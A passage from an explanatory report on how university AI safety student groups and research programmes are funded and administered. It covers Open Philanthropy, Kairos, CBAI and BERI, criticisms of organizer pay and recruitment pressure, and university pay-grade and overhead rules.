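These numbers measure attendance. Attending a program with 16 hours of reading and free meals does not commit anyone to a career in AI safety, but the groups hope it will lead to one. Stanford AI Alignment says its mission is to "accelerate students into highly-impactful careers in AI safety", as well as to build a community and do research.

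### Who supports the groups

The Harvard and MIT groups have their own support organization, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). Sometime after December 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.17 million to CBAI for the two groups' running costs, according to *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Student AI Safety Groups*. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* lists three other grants, of $387,741, $78,000 and $550,000, for outreach, education and a workshop for organizers from other universities. The four grants total about $2.2 million.

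The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) now also runs its own research fellowships. Its spring fellowship ran from February to April 2026 and had up to 15 places, according to *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*. *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* describes the nine-week summer round that followed, which came with a $10,000 stipend and free housing for people from outside the area. A Harvard student could therefore go from a first reading group to a full-time research project with support from the same charity.

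Most other groups now get outside help from Kairos, a charity that started in mid-2024. Open Philanthropy used to pay organizers directly through its University Organizer Fellowship. In summer 2025 it transferred support for most AI safety groups to Kairos, and effective altruism groups had to apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) instead. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to hand off its small grant programmes where possible, but still thought student groups did "extremely impactful work".

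Kairos's Pathfinder programme pairs each group organizer with a more experienced one, who helps with plans on regular calls. It also offers workshops, career advice and a library of articles on running a group. Experienced organizers can apply for funding without the mentoring. If a group has no legal entity, BERI acts as its fiscal sponsor, and the organizer gets a card with a spending limit instead of a payment to a personal bank account.

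Pathfinder was still running in late 2026. In *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, Kairos set an application deadline of 28 July and a first event on 7 August. The form takes about an hour and includes two video answers. In autumn 2025, Kairos had 65 organizers from 51 universities in 11 countries. It later reported that the programme had grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100.

Student-run AI safety groups will probably keep growing, because Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years. Only part of that money will reach student groups, since it must also cover a large research mentoring programme called SPAR, career workshops, a new incubator and other projects. Kairos wants to start more groups at top universities and pay regional organizers who would each support several groups.

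### The charge that donors bought the interest

In July 2023, Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post reported that wealthy technology donors were recruiting "an army of elite college students" to fight rogue AI. Her article, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), said AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in a year and a half. Open Philanthropy's new fellowship paid many of the groups' leaders. According to the article, Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline of talent."

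An Open Philanthropy employee, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, wrote that the half a billion dollars was roughly everything the funder had spent on AI over eight years. The employee added that under 5 per cent of it had gone to student groups, courses and similar activities. That would be less than $25 million, which is still a lot of money for student activities.

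The article also said a group could get up to $100,000 a year for expenses. Open Philanthropy replied with what it called a typical budget, with about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat. The total of about $7,500 suggests that most groups were fairly ordinary. The Harvard and MIT groups were exceptions, and the later $1.17 million grant for the two would have covered 156 budgets of that size.

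Donors paid for much of the organization behind student interest in AI risk, and some student groups depended on outside help. In Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, an organizer at a Brazilian university says that without the programme "the group wouldn't even exist". Kairos published this as praise, but a critic could also cite it as evidence of that dependence.

It is harder to show that donors created students' interest. Luby and Edwards's class was popular before Open Philanthropy's first grant, and Edwards soon found that some students worried more about AI destroying humanity than about surveillance or autonomous weapons. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within months Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's best-known scientists, were publicly warning about AI. Applications to SPAR have since risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos says many applicants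 mention recent events such as the Hugging Face incident. These events would have drawn some students to the groups even without donors' money.

Tiku's article also reported that Stanford AI Alignment kept some distance from the university's experts. Gabriel Mukobi, the student who announced the group in summer 2022, wrote that it would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", to limit the damage to its reputation. He drew the group as a tree that would "funnel" the most promising students up its trunk. Edwards, a co-leader of the group's sponsor, SERI, said online forums had created an "alternate universe" that cut out the academic world. He liked the writing there but missed the precision of expert review.

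This charge is well supported for 2022, since it rests on Mukobi's own plan and the view of a professor close to the group. It has probably weakened since then. Edwards said in 2023 that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment in Stanford's computer science department as "a regular Stanford class", and professors spoke at the 2025 workshop for the Harvard and MIT groups.

Mukobi's email advertising the group's for-credit seminar mentioned human extinction and free boba tea, but not effective altruism or longtermism. The subject was clear, but a student could have come without knowing that the seminar had links to a wider movement with its own views on careers and charity. Organizers could have fixed this by adding one sentence about their funding and affiliations.

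Timnit Gebru, formerly co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, objected to the subject itself, saying that people worried about speculative risks had "hijacked" the conversation at the expense of existing harms such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Open Philanthropy replied by analogy that concern about extreme sea-level rise does not distract people from today's bad weather. It also argued that biased algorithms and catastrophic failures share a cause, the difficulty of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. This second argument applies less well to harms that designers may intend, such as training a model on artists' work without paying them, which Gebru and other critics also object to.

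Neither side had evidence on whether students who joined AI safety groups would otherwise have worked on these other problems. Stanford students can now also study them through Stanford Critical AI, which brings together students and faculty to examine how AI reshapes power, ethics and governance. It launched in March 2026 with a grant from the university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics. Its existence suggests that the safety group has not crowded out every other way of thinking about AI on campus.

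### Pay for organizers

The figure in Tiku's article that attracted the most attention was a student leader's pay of up to $80,000 a year. Open Philanthropy replied that this was the maximum for a student who took a gap year to organize full time in an expensive city and that most grants were much smaller.

A month later Dave Banerjee, who had just resigned as president of Columbia's effective altruism group, made a similar complaint in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023). He wrote that he had received "an outrageous amount of money". He doubted that the money made organizers work harder, and thought most of them came from wealthy families. He suggested paying only students who needed the money, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour.

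Open Philanthropy's published pay scale, included in the replies to Banerjee, offered American undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 for a full-time year, scaled down for part-time work. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, the rate was $22.50 to $40 an hour, and a student who worked 15 hours a week for 30 weeks would have received roughly $10,000 to $18,000. Open Philanthropy was therefore right that $80,000 gave a poor idea of a typical grant. But one commenter remembered student jobs at Haverford College, a small American college, paying $9 to $10 an hour, less than half the lowest rate on Open Philanthropy's scale.

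Some organizers defended the funding. One wrote that after receiving it they had at least doubled their time on the group and no longer felt guilty about neglecting other work. Another commenter worried that high pay would attract people who cared mainly about the money and would be hard to dismiss. A third suspected that students who are paid to promote an idea gradually come to believe it because believing is more comfortable than doubting. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had data on it.

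The terms have changed since then:

| | Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Kairos, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate organizers in the US | $45,000 to $80,000 a year, pro rata | No personal pay listed |
| Other organizers in the US | $60,000 to $95,000 a year, pro rata | A stipend for some graduate students |
| Group expenses | Up to $100,000 a year; about $7,500 in a typical budget | $500 to start, then a budget drafted with a mentor |

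Kairos did not present the new terms as a response to critics. It said groups would get about as much as they had before, so Open Philanthropy may already have stopped paying most undergraduates by 2025. CEA gave some organizers smaller stipends. In its reply to Banerjee, it said that it had begun paying only those who asked, was holding back the full amount until the end of the semester, and was considering ending the stipends. The critics were largely right about pay, and the funders' later terms are close to what Banerjee asked for. Poorer students who now have to choose between organizing and a paid job may be worse off.

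### Rewards for agreement

Banerjee mainly criticized how students form their beliefs. Three months after he joined the Columbia group, it had helped him get to a conference and then a retreat in San Francisco. Almost everyone he met at the retreat told him AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home believing it. People rewarded him socially for saying so and nobody asked for his reasons, but when he later changed his mind, he had to justify himself.

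His best evidence comes from his own work as an organizer. At the end of an introductory course, he asked five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. One commenter objected that two out of five is hardly groupthink. That is true of the answers, but if an organizer follows up this selectively every term, the members who stay will increasingly agree with each other, even if the course never changes anyone's mind.

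Other organizers gave mixed accounts. One described an "almost identical" experience and was sure they could get money from CEA by pretending to prioritize AI safety, though they had not tried. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of these problems. The Waterloo group paid nobody, ran no introductory course and helped students with projects such as a cheap air purifier. Its organizer asked which groups Banerjee had studied and suggested that only Columbia's needed fixing. Banerjee had acknowledged that he knew other groups mainly through conversations with their organizers. His post therefore shows that the problem existed at Columbia and probably elsewhere, but it does not show how common the problem was.

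Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied that he had felt similar pressure to hold particular beliefs. He pointed out that a group can count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. The head of CEA's university groups team said the team interviewed organizers and put counterarguments to them. She said it most often turned groups down because their organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments. This is a sensible test, and it contradicts the other organizer's guess about how to get funded.

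MacAskill also proposed that AI safety should have its own movement. Separate groups address part of Banerjee's complaint, because an AI safety group makes its priority clear in its name, whereas an effective altruism group promises an open inquiry into how to do the most good. Columbia now has such an AI safety group, CAIAC. But students can still feel pressure to agree about how dangerous AI is. According to *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026), organizers who join Pathfinder must have a strong interest in AI safety and be able to explain the main concerns to a beginner. The published criteria do not require them to explain the main objections, which CEA asks about in its interviews, although Pathfinder's application may test for this.

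Retreats also continue. Banerjee argued that they weaken people's judgment, because newcomers spend days in a strange place hearing confident claims they have no time to check. CEA's team leader apologized for Banerjee's experience but said students rarely get time away from daily life to think about big ideas, and advised them to keep friends outside the movement. Kairos planned six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026. It considers them the best way it knows to move people already familiar with the subject into full-time work. Workshops could do this by giving people time to think or by putting social pressure on them, so their success at changing careers cannot settle the dispute.

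### Pressure towards a few careers

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, an earlier criticism that Banerjee cites, attributes some of the pressure to the movement's belief that it is short of talented people. According to this criticism, the movement therefore tries to produce more committed members, even though it needs only certain kinds of talent and its job openings attract far too many applicants. A former organizer at Brandeis University noticed a related problem. In *Why do I find myself less involved in EA?*, the organizer recalls slowly realizing that some organizers and staff thought most of a group's value came from recruiting and training more organizers.

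The usual defence is that everyone recruits on campus. Commenters on Banerjee's post mentioned university chaplains, Christian and environmental groups that pay students, and PETA, an animal rights charity that pays students to arrange protests. Banerjee had joined partly to get away from what he called Columbia's "sellout culture", so he was used to classmates being drawn into careers they might not have chosen. In *My Lament to EA*, a reply from someone involved in CEA's support for groups defends the focus on top universities by saying that their students later have the most influence, a reason that banks and consulting firms could also give.

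This defence works against the claim that recruiting students is improper in itself, but it is weaker when the recruiter looks like an ordinary classmate. A student at a bank's drinks reception knows who is paying and why, but a student in a reading group may not know that the facilitator reports to a funder that hopes to see job placements. Telling students about this relationship would solve the problem and take almost no effort.

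The stakes of recruiting students have also risen. Kairos says its most promising participants now begin useful work in about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected, and sees this as a reason to invest more in university groups. It attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led more people to make "highly risky" moves such as dropping out of university. Kairos does not say that organizers recommend this, but a student considering dropping out should get advice from someone whose programme would not count her new job as a success.

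## University rules on hiring, paying and buying

Universities designed most of their hiring and spending rules for permanent departments. A five-person research group has few staff to deal with these rules, and a ten-week programme has little time to follow them.

### Pay grades and hiring

Large universities usually sort jobs into grades, each with a minimum and maximum salary. At the University of California, which includes Berkeley, the grade depends on the complexity of the work, the skills required, the job market and the pay of comparable staff. *Salary and Pay*, from the university's central office (UCOP), says every position must be evaluated this way. Under *PPSM-30* (2026), a draft revision of the university's pay policy, a salary must fall within the range for the job title unless a senior official approves an exception.

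The main purpose is fairness. Two people who do similar work should earn similar amounts, even if one works for a professor with a larger grant.

Exceptions are possible but slow to arrange. UC Merced's *Request for Exception to PPSM30* (2016), a form from another of the university's campuses, routes the request from the department through recruitment staff, the head of human resources and a vice chancellor to the chancellor. UCOP requires human resources to approve every outside offer for jobs in its own office before a manager makes it, and offers in the top quarter of the pay range need a more senior signature. A department filling a permanent post can probably wait for these approvals, but a summer programme that needs someone by June may lose its candidate.

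University salary limits can be narrow. In early 2026, UC Berkeley's advert *Research Software Engineer/Data Scientist (6104C)* listed a post at an environmental data centre with a salary of $111,000 to $116,000. According to the advert, the university should not offer a salary outside that range, so the centre could offer an outstanding candidate at most $5,000 more than a barely acceptable one.

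The most extreme case is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024. By the institute's account, the faculty that housed it had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020.

### The software engineer

*Hiring Programmers in Academia*, a post that seems to date from 2022, describes a professor who wanted to hire a software engineer for a research project. A senior engineer at Google earned about $350,000 a year, while the professor's university would pay at most about $100,000 for a full-time post. The limit came from the university's approach to pay, so it would have applied however large the professor's grant was.

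The university would pay more for temporary work, perhaps $180,000 to $270,000 a year without benefits, since a temporary worker gives up job security. The professor could also try to justify a higher rate by asking for more skills. The post describes a job description with so many requirements that it first seemed to reflect a misunderstanding of what the project needed. If required skills help determine a job's grade, as at the University of California, the long list makes sense, but it may put off people who could have done the work well.

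Other researchers had used a more dubious workaround, hiring someone for 40 hours a week on paper with the understanding that the person would work much less. An engineer paid $100,000 could match the hourly rate of a $350,000 job at Google by working about 11 hours a week (40 × 100,000 / 350,000). The professor had not done this. It puts false hours on the payroll record, which could amount to fraud on a government grant.

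A professor who follows the rules therefore needs an experienced engineer who will give up as much as $250,000 a year. The post concludes that effective altruism projects in universities often have to hire people from the movement, who care enough about the work to accept the lower salary. The pay limit also favours people with savings or no children to support, and it may leave a group with fewer outsiders to question its assumptions.

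Some people accept low pay for other reasons. One commenter took a programming job at a research institute mainly to get "software developer" on their CV.

The example is an anecdote from one anonymous professor, although the professor did review the post. Berkeley's job adverts suggest that the pay ceiling depends heavily on the grade. UC Berkeley's *R&D Engineer 5* offers $145,000 to $200,000 for a job at a wireless research centre. *AI Research Software Engineer* (2026), from Berkeley Lab, a nearby government laboratory run by the University of California, gives an expected salary equivalent to about $117,000 to $161,000 a year. A professor who can justify a senior grade may therefore be able to offer twice as much as the professor in the post, though still far less than Google paid.

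An employee also costs more than their salary. Stanford's *Rates* (2021), a page the university has since updated, gives a benefits charge of 32.4 per cent for regular staff in the year to August 2026. An engineer with a $100,000 salary would cost a grant at least $132,400 before overhead. The charge was only 8.3 per cent for appointments of under six months, which may partly explain why universities can pay temporary staff more.

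Commenters on the post suggested that a funder could top up the university salary to the market rate, or that a separate organization could employ engineers and lend them to professors. The top-up would solve the professor's problem, but colleagues in the same office would then earn very different salaries for similar work, which pay grades are meant to prevent. Another commenter suspected that professors start companies largely to avoid university bureaucracy.

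### Buying things and getting the money back

Universities generally prefer staff to buy from approved suppliers, with whom the university has already agreed prices and terms. Someone who wants to use another supplier may have to get it approved first, or pay personally and claim the money back with receipts. These checks make it harder for an employee to send business to a relative or invent a purchase.

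University purchasing systems handle laptops better than small or unusual purchases. University researchers can have BERI, the support charity, pay for monthly software subscriptions, buy from suppliers their university does not support, or hire a research assistant for a month at two days' notice. Waiting for reimbursement is hardest on students. A professor can probably wait several weeks for $600, but a student who has paid for a group's retreat may need the money for rent.

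Slow hiring can also take up researchers' time. In 2017, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI was still trying to hire a web developer through the university, so BERI lent it a contractor. Smitha Milli, who was about to start a PhD there, had been running the website herself. She said the contractor usually finished a task the same day, which left her more time to learn about AI safety.

The evidence for these effects is mostly anecdotal. Milli's comment appeared in BERI's funding application, and Open Philanthropy, which awarded the funding, said only that it had the impression that universities have difficulty paying for support services. A better test would compare how long the same purchase takes through a university and through a charity.

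### Contractors abroad, outside students and visas

A university that pays a contractor in another country must consider the laws of both countries. An American university has to check the contractor against sanctions lists and find out where the work will be done, which affects whether it must withhold US tax. It may also need to decide whether local law would treat the contractor as an employee. These checks can take as much effort for a $500 illustration as for a $50,000 contract, so they are especially burdensome for small groups.

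Paying students is easier if they already attend the university. At Stanford, however, students who work for the university in a term when they are not registered, including the summer, must become "contingent employees", which adds the 8.3 per cent benefits charge. If SERI paid its $8,000 stipend as a wage, each unregistered student would cost $8,664. The university also needs to check that a stipend is not really a wage, because wages bring tax and minimum-pay obligations.

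A university usually has to give a student from elsewhere a formal status, such as visiting researcher, before it can pay her. Stanford has a category for stipends to visitors who are not enrolled there, so the rules do not prevent an open fellowship. But a programme would have to arrange this for every outsider, for a fellowship of only ten weeks. In both of SERI's open summers, the stipend money went to BERI.

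Visas are a separate problem, because governments set the rules and universities decide how much help to offer. In the United States, an international student generally needs specific permission to take paid work away from her own university, and someone living abroad needs a visa that allows the work. A university that sponsors visitors has to keep records and report to the government, and if it makes serious mistakes, it may lose the right to sponsor anyone, including its regular students. Universities are understandably hesitant to take this risk for a ten-week visitor, so XLab, for example, has to turn away good applicants who lack permission to work.

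### Students' safety, clubs and the university's name

A university is partly responsible for the safety of students in its classes and buildings. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence during curricular activities. A university may therefore want to know who will supervise visiting students, who is insured and whom to call in an emergency.

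Universities also check the people they hire. The successful candidate for the Berkeley engineering job had to disclose any official finding of misconduct from the previous seven years, including sexual harassment, and any current proceedings. A programme that recruits mentors through friends might never ask about past misconduct. Fellows particularly need these checks because they depend on their mentors for references and often live with the people they work with.

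A student club usually has to register and name its officers before it can book rooms, and many universities control the accounts that hold clubs' money, which protects the money when the treasurer graduates. These rules can be awkward for a club with an outside donor, since the university may not let the club pay its officers, or may charge more for a room if it thinks an outside charity is the real organizer. Organizers of AI safety groups have publicly argued far more about recruitment and pay than about rooms, so these rules are probably more of an irritation than a serious obstacle.

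Universities restrict the use of their names because using the name suggests that the university endorses the activity. A student group may have to make clear that students run it, and an independent fellowship cannot call itself a university programme just because professors mentor its fellows. MATS, for example, dropped SERI from its name when it became independent.

### What overhead leaves for research

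Universities charge overhead as a percentage of direct costs, meaning the money spent on the project itself. If every direct cost carries the charge, the total grant is the direct costs plus the rate times the direct costs. The amount left for the project is therefore:

direct = total / (1 + rate)

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* allows a university to charge the funder at most 10 per cent of a project's direct costs for overhead. If the total budget is $100,000, this leaves $100,000 / 1.10, or $90,909, for direct costs. A common mistake is to budget $10,000 for overhead and $90,000 for the project, which exceeds the cap because $10,000 is about 11 per cent of $90,000.

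The rates that universities negotiate with the US government are much higher. MIT's *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* gives a provisional on-campus rate of 62 per cent for the year that began in July 2026. The University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025) lists 60.5 per cent as Berkeley's latest rate. *Contracts & Grants*, from Berkeley's science museum, the Lawrence Hall of Science, gives the same figure.

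| Rate | Left for the project from $100,000 | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $0 |
| 8% (Stanford's charge on gifts) | $92,593 | $7,407 |
| 10% (Coefficient Giving's cap) | $90,909 | $9,091 |
| 54% (Stanford research, year to August 2026) | $64,935 | $35,065 |
| 60.5% (Berkeley research) | $62,305 | $37,695 |
| 62% (MIT research, provisional) | $61,728 | $38,272 |

$100,000 would pay for 12 fellows at SERI's 2026 stipend of $8,000 with no overhead, or 11 with overhead at the cap. The 62 per cent rate should not be applied to stipends in the same way, because on federal grants MIT does not charge overhead on fellowships, tuition, equipment or rent. If half of a project's direct costs were fellowships, the effective rate would be 31 per cent and the project would keep $76,336 of the $100,000.

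A donor who offers money on condition that the university takes no overhead may not get the terms in the first row of the table either. Stanford applies its 8 per cent "infrastructure charge" to most gifts and to private grants with no overhead. If the donor won't pay, the department can ask to pay from another fund, but Stanford must refuse the money if the provost and chief financial officer do not agree. The process is easier for private research grants, where the department pays the charge if the funder has a written policy against indirect costs, so a published policy helps the professor as well as the funder.

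Overhead pays for buildings, utilities, security, accounting and compliance with government rules, according to The Scientist's *Indirect Cost Caps*, an article from the University of California. The government has capped the administrative part at 26 per cent since 1991, according to Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates & Recovery* (2026), a report for university associations. MIT charges only 5.9 per cent for research off campus, which suggests that most of its 62 per cent rate is for buildings and other facilities. A group of philosophers needs much less of this than a chemistry laboratory does, but the rate is the same for both. When a funder pays only 10 per cent, however, the university may have to cover some of the group's costs from other income.

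The federal government has tried to cut these rates. In February 2025, the National Institutes of Health announced a 15 per cent cap, which the courts blocked. The administration then did not appeal to the Supreme Court by the deadline (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap*). A newer proposal would favour institutions with lower rates when applications are otherwise equal (Mondaq, 2026, *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules*). The White House cannot finalize it before mid-December 2026 (Knott, 2026, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*). These changes would not directly affect Coefficient Giving's cap, but a university that lost federal overhead might become less willing to accept private grants with 10 per cent overhead.

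### The case for the rules

The university's other programmers, who may do equally difficult work on less fashionable subjects for $100,000, see the engineer's case differently. If each professor could pay whatever a donor allowed, salaries would depend on which subjects rich donors liked. The University of California's draft policy allows raises when a department has trouble recruiting people with specialized skills, but someone other than the professor must agree.

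Open hiring also matters more in a field where many people know each other. The quickest way to hire is to ask a friend for a name, but this keeps a small community hiring from within. A public advert gives outsiders a chance, although a rule that favours internal candidates has the opposite effect.

Universities require receipts and timesheets partly because they need them to get grant money. Federal research grants usually work by reimbursement, and universities must document their costs before charging them to a grant, according to a court ruling on Defense Department grants published by FindLaw. Most of the programmes here use private money, which may come with lighter conditions, but universities probably don't run a separate, looser accounting system for them. Private donors also have reason to want someone to check that the activities they fund, such as retreats, took place.

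The rules are most defensible where they protect students, and least so where checking takes far more work than the sum involved justifies. A university could keep its misconduct checks while letting a professor spend $200 on software without prior approval.

### What comes back after leaving

A programme that leaves its university no longer has to follow the university's pay grades, but it must still run payroll, deduct taxes and give employees the benefits the law requires. If it treats a full-time worker as a contractor, the tax authorities may reject this and demand the unpaid taxes. It has to buy its own insurance, which in Britain must cover injuries to employees. Larger charities also generally need an independent check of their accounts. The programme must write its own complaints procedure and respond itself if a fellow has a breakdown.

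ERA sponsors visas for its fellows, but BERI does not offer visa sponsorship even for its own second-in-command, according to its job advert *Deputy Director*. A programme that wants international fellows therefore cannot assume that a support organization will sponsor their visas.

Someone still has to do the paperwork, and a donor pays for it, though a professor may never see it. In *BERI is hiring*, an earlier deputy director reports spending 35 per cent of their working time over the previous year on direct support for university groups, including hiring rounds, payments and reimbursements.

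BERI's first large budget, from 2017, gives a rough idea of what its help costs. BERI asked for $162,490 for its own core operations over 18 months and $241,400 for contractors to help the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The core budget was therefore 67 per cent of the contractor budget, slightly more than MIT's current overhead rate. The comparison is harsh on BERI, because it was only months old and its core staff could also serve other groups. If it had raised the further $245,810 it wanted for contractors, the figure would have fallen to 33 per cent.

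## The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative: how a charity spends money for university groups

BERI was only months old when it drew up that first large budget. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked full time on AI safety, had founded it in February 2017 and ran it as a volunteer. He wanted to spend at most one day a week managing it. A part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors did the rest of the work. BERI had about $50,000 available, including pledged donations it had not yet received and a $5,000 loan. By 2026, BERI reported that it had spent more than $33 million on programmes since 2017.

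### From grants to services

BERI's first client was Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Critch worked as a research scientist. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890, the amount BERI had requested for its core staff and for contractors to help CHAI. BERI wanted to hire a machine learning engineer, an event coordinator, an illustrator and someone to format papers, among others.

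BERI had a sensible reason for hiring engineers from outside the university. Academic careers depend mainly on publications, so young researchers gain little from tidying up software or reproducing someone else's results, but contractors who want jobs in industry can use that work to impress employers.

BERI soon began making grants as well. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI announced its first two grants in September 2017, and Jaan Tallinn gave the grants programme about $5 million that December. By March 2018 BERI had awarded roughly $1.4 million to other organizations. The Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that teaches reasoning skills, received about $1 million of this, including $800,000 towards a permanent venue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, received $200,000.

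Critch had co-founded the first of these organizations and had been a research fellow at the second, so nearly nine tenths of BERI's early grant money went to places where he had personal ties. The field was so small that a grant-maker who avoided everyone he knew would have had few people left to fund, and Tallinn had his own long experience of it. But such close ties make independent review more important. In January 2018 BERI set up a separate body, the BERI Support Fund, to add oversight of its grants.

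In August 2019 BERI announced that it would hand over the grants it made to organizations with Tallinn's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started that year with about $2 million from BERI's grants programme. According to its tax filing for 2022, which the website Intellispect reproduces, BERI closed the last of its old grant programmes that year and passed the remaining money to other charities.

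Sawyer Bernath took over as head of BERI in 2020, and helping university groups became its main work. BERI had 14 university collaborations in January 2022 and, according to BERI (2024), 37 in January 2024. In 2023 it took on twice as many new collaborators as in any previous year. Elizabeth Cooper, who joined as deputy director in spring 2023, later succeeded Bernath.

BERI's latest totals are harder to interpret. On its 2026 homepage, BERI says it has supported more than 150 groups and projects and more than 550 people since 2017, but elsewhere on the page it gives the number of groups and projects as over 115 or over 105. The $33 million covers more than university services. In July 2023 BERI valued its administrative and operational support at just over $6 million, up from the $4 million it had reported 14 months earlier. Programme spending would also include the grants BERI used to make.

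### From a request to a payment

BERI has usually invited applications from research groups and individual academics once a year, giving them about six weeks to respond. In 2023 it called the successful applicants "trial collaborators". A trial lets BERI find out whether it can help a group before the group comes to depend on BERI.

The example of the research assistant hired at two days' notice comes from Bernath's *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022). If a professor on the programme needs such an assistant to finish collecting data before a deadline, she writes to her contact at BERI, describes the job and suggests any candidate she has in mind.

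BERI then has to decide whether it can pay. In 2017, its executive director vetted every task for likely impact and whether someone else could do it just as well. Later, BERI vetted the group's mission at the start and then tried to help in whatever way the group needed, which makes routine requests much quicker to handle. As a charity, it must still spend its money on a charitable purpose, not for anyone's private benefit. It could pay someone to collect data for a study of pandemics, but not to paint the professor's house. If a donor gave the money for a particular purpose, the request must fit that purpose too.

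If the answer is yes, BERI agrees terms with the assistant and pays them directly, so the university does not have to create a job. The professor directs the work. For longer jobs, BERI's original policy was to try people on small projects first, typically for two months. It expected to try several people for some roles.

BERI can pay a group's software subscription each month, so nobody in the group has to claim the money back. Groups can also use an Uber account for travel. When a group wants to hire a contractor in another country, BERI does the legal and tax checks that the university would otherwise have to do. The checks still take time, but a charity that pays foreign contractors regularly can learn to do them efficiently.

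In *BERI is hiring*, Cooper reports that about half of this work was unplanned, including new requests from collaborators. She logged 80 timesheet entries in two weeks, for tasks that took between one minute and two and a half hours. She spent 15 per cent of her time on finance, such as approving card payments and preparing for the annual audit.

Bernath also hoped that removing these obstacles would improve researchers' morale. He asked whether academics working on animal welfare or global poverty might benefit from a similar charity, since the need for software subscriptions isn't specific to existential risk. One commenter doubted that effective altruism had enough organized university research in those fields to need one.

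### Free services, earmarked money and fiscal sponsorship

BERI spends money for groups under three arrangements. The simplest is a free service, which BERI pays for from its general funds, so a professor who gets a month's help does not need a grant of her own. Donors give to BERI, and BERI decides which requests to meet. In October 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 so that BERI could take more groups into its 2024 cohort.

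Under the second arrangement, a donor gives BERI money for one group or project. BERI has to keep track of this money separately and cannot use it for another group, even if the other group needs it more urgently. Most of Open Philanthropy's grants to BERI seem to be of this kind, and they vary greatly in size:

| What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|
| A computing cluster for CHAI and a part-time administrator to run it | $1,126,160 |
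| Frameworks for managing AI risk and analysis of AI standards, 2024 | $713,000 |
| Stipends for SERI's summer fellowship, 2021 | $210,000 |
| Berkeley's InterACT Laboratory | $59,400 |
| A workshop on technical AI governance, 2025 | $56,915 |
| The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $35,000 |
| MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, over three years | $30,000 |

A large earmarked grant can pay for something close to a permanent department. According to Good Ventures, the CHAI grant covered the equipment and the person to look after it. Good Ventures also notes that Open Philanthropy made a separate grant to Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for work related to the AI risk frameworks. The university and the charity could therefore each pay for part of the work, as they later did for Chicago's XLab. The workshop grant, also listed by Good Ventures, supported a single event at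 a machine learning conference in Vancouver.

The third arrangement is fiscal sponsorship, for projects with no legal entity of their own. A sponsor holds the project's money, makes sure the project spends it on charitable purposes, and files tax returns, according to Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. BERI sponsors student groups this way through Kairos's programme.

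If BERI closed, SERI would lose a convenient way to pay people but would still be part of Stanford, whereas a sponsored project would have to find another charity to hold its money and take over its contracts. BERI also bears more responsibility for a sponsored project, because no university supervises the project's staff or handles complaints about them.

More than four-fifths of the money that BERI would receive under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendations was meant for other groups and projects. The fund recommended $549,000 for BERI's own general support and about $2.47 million for six other groups and projects whose grants BERI would receive, including $1.4 million for the Oxford China Policy Lab and $329,000 for XLab. These figures exclude another $786,000 that the fund lists as separate additions to four of the six grants.

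### The SERI stipends of 2021

Open Philanthropy's $210,000 for SERI's 2021 summer fellowship is an example of an earmarked grant. SERI ran the programme, and BERI passed the money on to the students. It was enough for 28 stipends if the rate was still $7,500, as in 2020.

This assumes that BERI kept nothing for its own costs, which fits the stated purpose of the grant. If the money had gone through Stanford instead, with overhead at the 10 per cent cap that Coefficient Giving now applies, $210,000 / 1.10, or $190,909, would have been left for stipends. That is enough for 25 students. The gain of three places from using BERI is useful but small, and it would disappear if the university agreed not to charge overhead on stipends.

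Convenience probably mattered more. The fellowship was open to applicants around the world that year, so Stanford would have had to give each outsider a formal status before paying them. BERI had to do its own checks but could skip that step.

Like Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund probably gave BERI money to hold for SERI. Longterm Wiki lists the grant as $333,000 for general support, so it could have paid for things other than stipends.

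### What collaborators said in 2022

In January 2022 BERI asked 58 people what difference it had made to their projects. It included at least one person from each of its 14 university collaborations, and 28 people replied anonymously. On average, they gave these answers:

| Effect of BERI's help | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| The project would probably not have happened without it | 35% |
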